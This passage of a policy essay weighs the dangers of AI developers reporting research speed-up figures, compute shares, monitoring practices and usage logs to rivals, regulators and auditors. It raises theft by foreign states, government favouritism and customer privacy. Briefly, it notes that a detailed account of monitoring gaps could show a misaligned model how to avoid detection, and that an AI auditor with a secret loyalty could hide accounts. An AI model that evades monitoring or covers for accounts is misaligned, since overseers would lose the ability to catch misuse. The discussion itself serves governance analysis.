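Still, METR's headline figure of 1.9 may not have told rivals much. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in a system card, and the difference was well within the margin of error. Competitors could also see how good the released models were. And in September, before METR published anything, Dario Amodei had called for an industry slowdown because AI was speeding up its own development. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. There is no clear case of a company speeding up in response to a rival's figures, but that doesn't prove disclosure is harmless, since a company that did so would be unlikely to admit it.

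Secrecy can also intensify a race. A developer without figures for its rivals has to guess their pace, and the cautious guess is that they are moving fast. That is partly why Larsen and Dean want public reports. A report could calm rivals or alarm them, depending mostly on what it reveals. If a 15% cap on capabilities research were enforced, regular figures near 15% would reassure rivals. Without a limit, the same reports might only show developers how quickly the others were speeding up, so the objection that reporting fuels a race is strongest under the present voluntary arrangement.

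Publishing the figures later would make them somewhat less sensitive, but the same delay hides more progress as research accelerates. If Anthropic really is moving at twice its earlier pace, a three-month delay now hides about as much progress as a six-month delay did before October 2025.

Developers could also use rivals' reports to justify their own internal rules. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer might point to a competitor with weaker rules and argue that its own are good enough. A regulator could counter this by setting a minimum standard, but a voluntary scheme has none.

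### What foreign states could learn or steal

Foreign governments could also read public reports. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months. It thinks much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in America and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. If that is right, compute shares would help Chinese developers little, and they would gain far more from the kind of detail Anthropic removed from METR's report.

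Confidential reports would be worth stealing. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against government hackers, so a determined state might steal the logs directly from a developer. But each copy sent to an auditor or regulator could also be stolen, and an office that held detailed reports from every developer would be a better target than any single company. Charnock and colleagues recommend the encrypted file transfers and secure document systems that auditors use in other industries. These would make theft harder, but they can't stop an official with legitimate access from selling a copy.

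Employees' names are a particular worry. Charnock and colleagues would let regulators know which employees have access to internal models. An intelligence service that stole the list would know whom to bribe, blackmail or phish. The numbers that Delaney and colleagues ask for, such as how many people can retrain a model, would be much less useful to a thief. The regulator could receive only the numbers, and the auditor could read the names on the company's premises without taking a copy.

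Charnock and colleagues also separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch specific violations. A developer can usually describe its alignment training without exposing a weakness, but a detailed account of its monitoring could show a spy, or a misaligned model that read it, how to avoid detection. For covert exploitation, the most sensitive information would be a list of the accounts and tools that the monitors don't cover, which would be as useful to a dishonest insider as to the auditor who needs it.

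### Governments as readers

The law would require companies to send the reports to the government, and officials could use them to favour one company over another. An official who knew when each developer's next training run would finish could warn a friendly competitor, or time an investigation to delay a launch. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its strongest models. A government can do that without a compute report, but a detailed one would make it easier to find a pretext and choose the most damaging moment.

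The AI Futures Project considers government malice in comparing two ways of slowing AI down. Under the first, outside assessors would estimate how much danger each company creates, and the government might require it to stay below, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A hostile official could pressure the assessors, and bias in their estimate would be hard to prove. Under the second, all frontier developers would face the same limit on how they use their compute. The AI Futures Project says a government couldn't use such a limit to punish a company it disliked. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but that would be easier to catch than a biased estimate.

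This is a good argument for preferring compute rules to risk estimates, but a uniform rule can still be unfair. Suppose a government required developers to use at least 70% of their running chips for outside customers. A developer with a million chips whose customers already needed 700,000 of them could carry on as before. A developer with the same number of chips whose customers needed only 300,000 could run about 429,000 in total and would have to leave the other 571,000 idle. An official who had seen every company's compute shares in the reports could pick a percentage that favoured one developer and crippled its rival, and the rule would still look neutral.

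Officials would keep other kinds of discretion. Someone has to set the conversion rates between chip types, which would matter a lot to a company like Google that uses many of its own chips. Under the AI Futures Project's August plan, auditors would decide which safety research could stay partly secret, and the government would adjust the required shares as models improved. The government could also audit one company every month and another every two years.

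The AI Futures Project's argument covers the rule but not the data officials need to enforce it. Even if a cap applied equally to everyone, an official could still search the records for something else. An independent auditor could limit this by keeping the records and telling the government only whether each company had complied. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could certify such auditors, as some governments do with the organisations that inspect ships. It also lists representatives of rival companies as possible auditors. They would be good at spotting tricks, but they would see their competitors' research plans, and a company might reasonably prefer to have the government see its records instead.

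If the government receives only a yes or no answer, however, legislators can't tell whether the executive is misusing a developer's models. Sending reports to all major parties, as Forethought suggests, would help, but it would also mean more copies and probably more leaks. Congress could also demand particular documents when it had a reason to. Mowshowitz supports Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. A subpoena would get Congress the evidence that Anthropic redacted without making it public. But the majority party usually decides whether to issue one, so it is a weak check on a president whose party controls both chambers.

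### Customers and staff in the log

Dean and Larsen's log would contain full transcripts of customers' conversations, except where zero data retention applies. If a government could search it, officials could read the questions of millions of people with no connection to AI research. Even without the text, usage totals for each account would reveal some information. An official who knew which account belonged to a newspaper might notice its use triple in one week and guess that the paper was working through a large leak.

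Network taps copy the data passing between machines so that an auditor can check what the chips are doing. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that careless use of these devices could expose customers' data, though it thinks technical measures could reduce the risk. It also suggests that AI auditors could protect privacy, because a person who reads a conversation may remember it, whereas an auditor can shut down an AI system and wipe its memory. An AI auditor could run on the developer's own machines, read the transcripts there and report only that, for example, 12 of 5,000 accounts needed a closer look.

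If the AI auditor were the developer's own model, a secret loyalty could make it overlook the accounts that mattered. Nobody could question the system about its reasons once it had been wiped. The developer would have to preserve the transcripts, with hashes held by the auditor, so that a second system from a different supplier could repeat the search.

Zero data retention protects customers such as hospitals and law firms better than any of these methods, because it leaves no transcripts for anyone to leak or demand. It would also protect a government agency spying on its opponents. Abolishing it would expose many honest customers to catch a few dishonest ones. But Dean and Larsen's exception for zero data retention also covers internal inference, where no customer's privacy is at stake. A rule could require developers to keep transcripts for all staff accounts without changing customers'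 contracts. That would preserve records of insiders who use models to trade or lobby, but not of a government that uses a model as a customer.

Employees would lose some privacy under that rule, and potential whistleblowers could lose more. An engineer who used the company's model to help draft a complaint to a regulator would leave a copy in a log that the company's leaders could read. Developers probably keep many of these logs already. Whistleblowers would be safer if the law barred leaders from searching staff logs without telling the auditor, and if the auditor kept its own record of who had searched for what.
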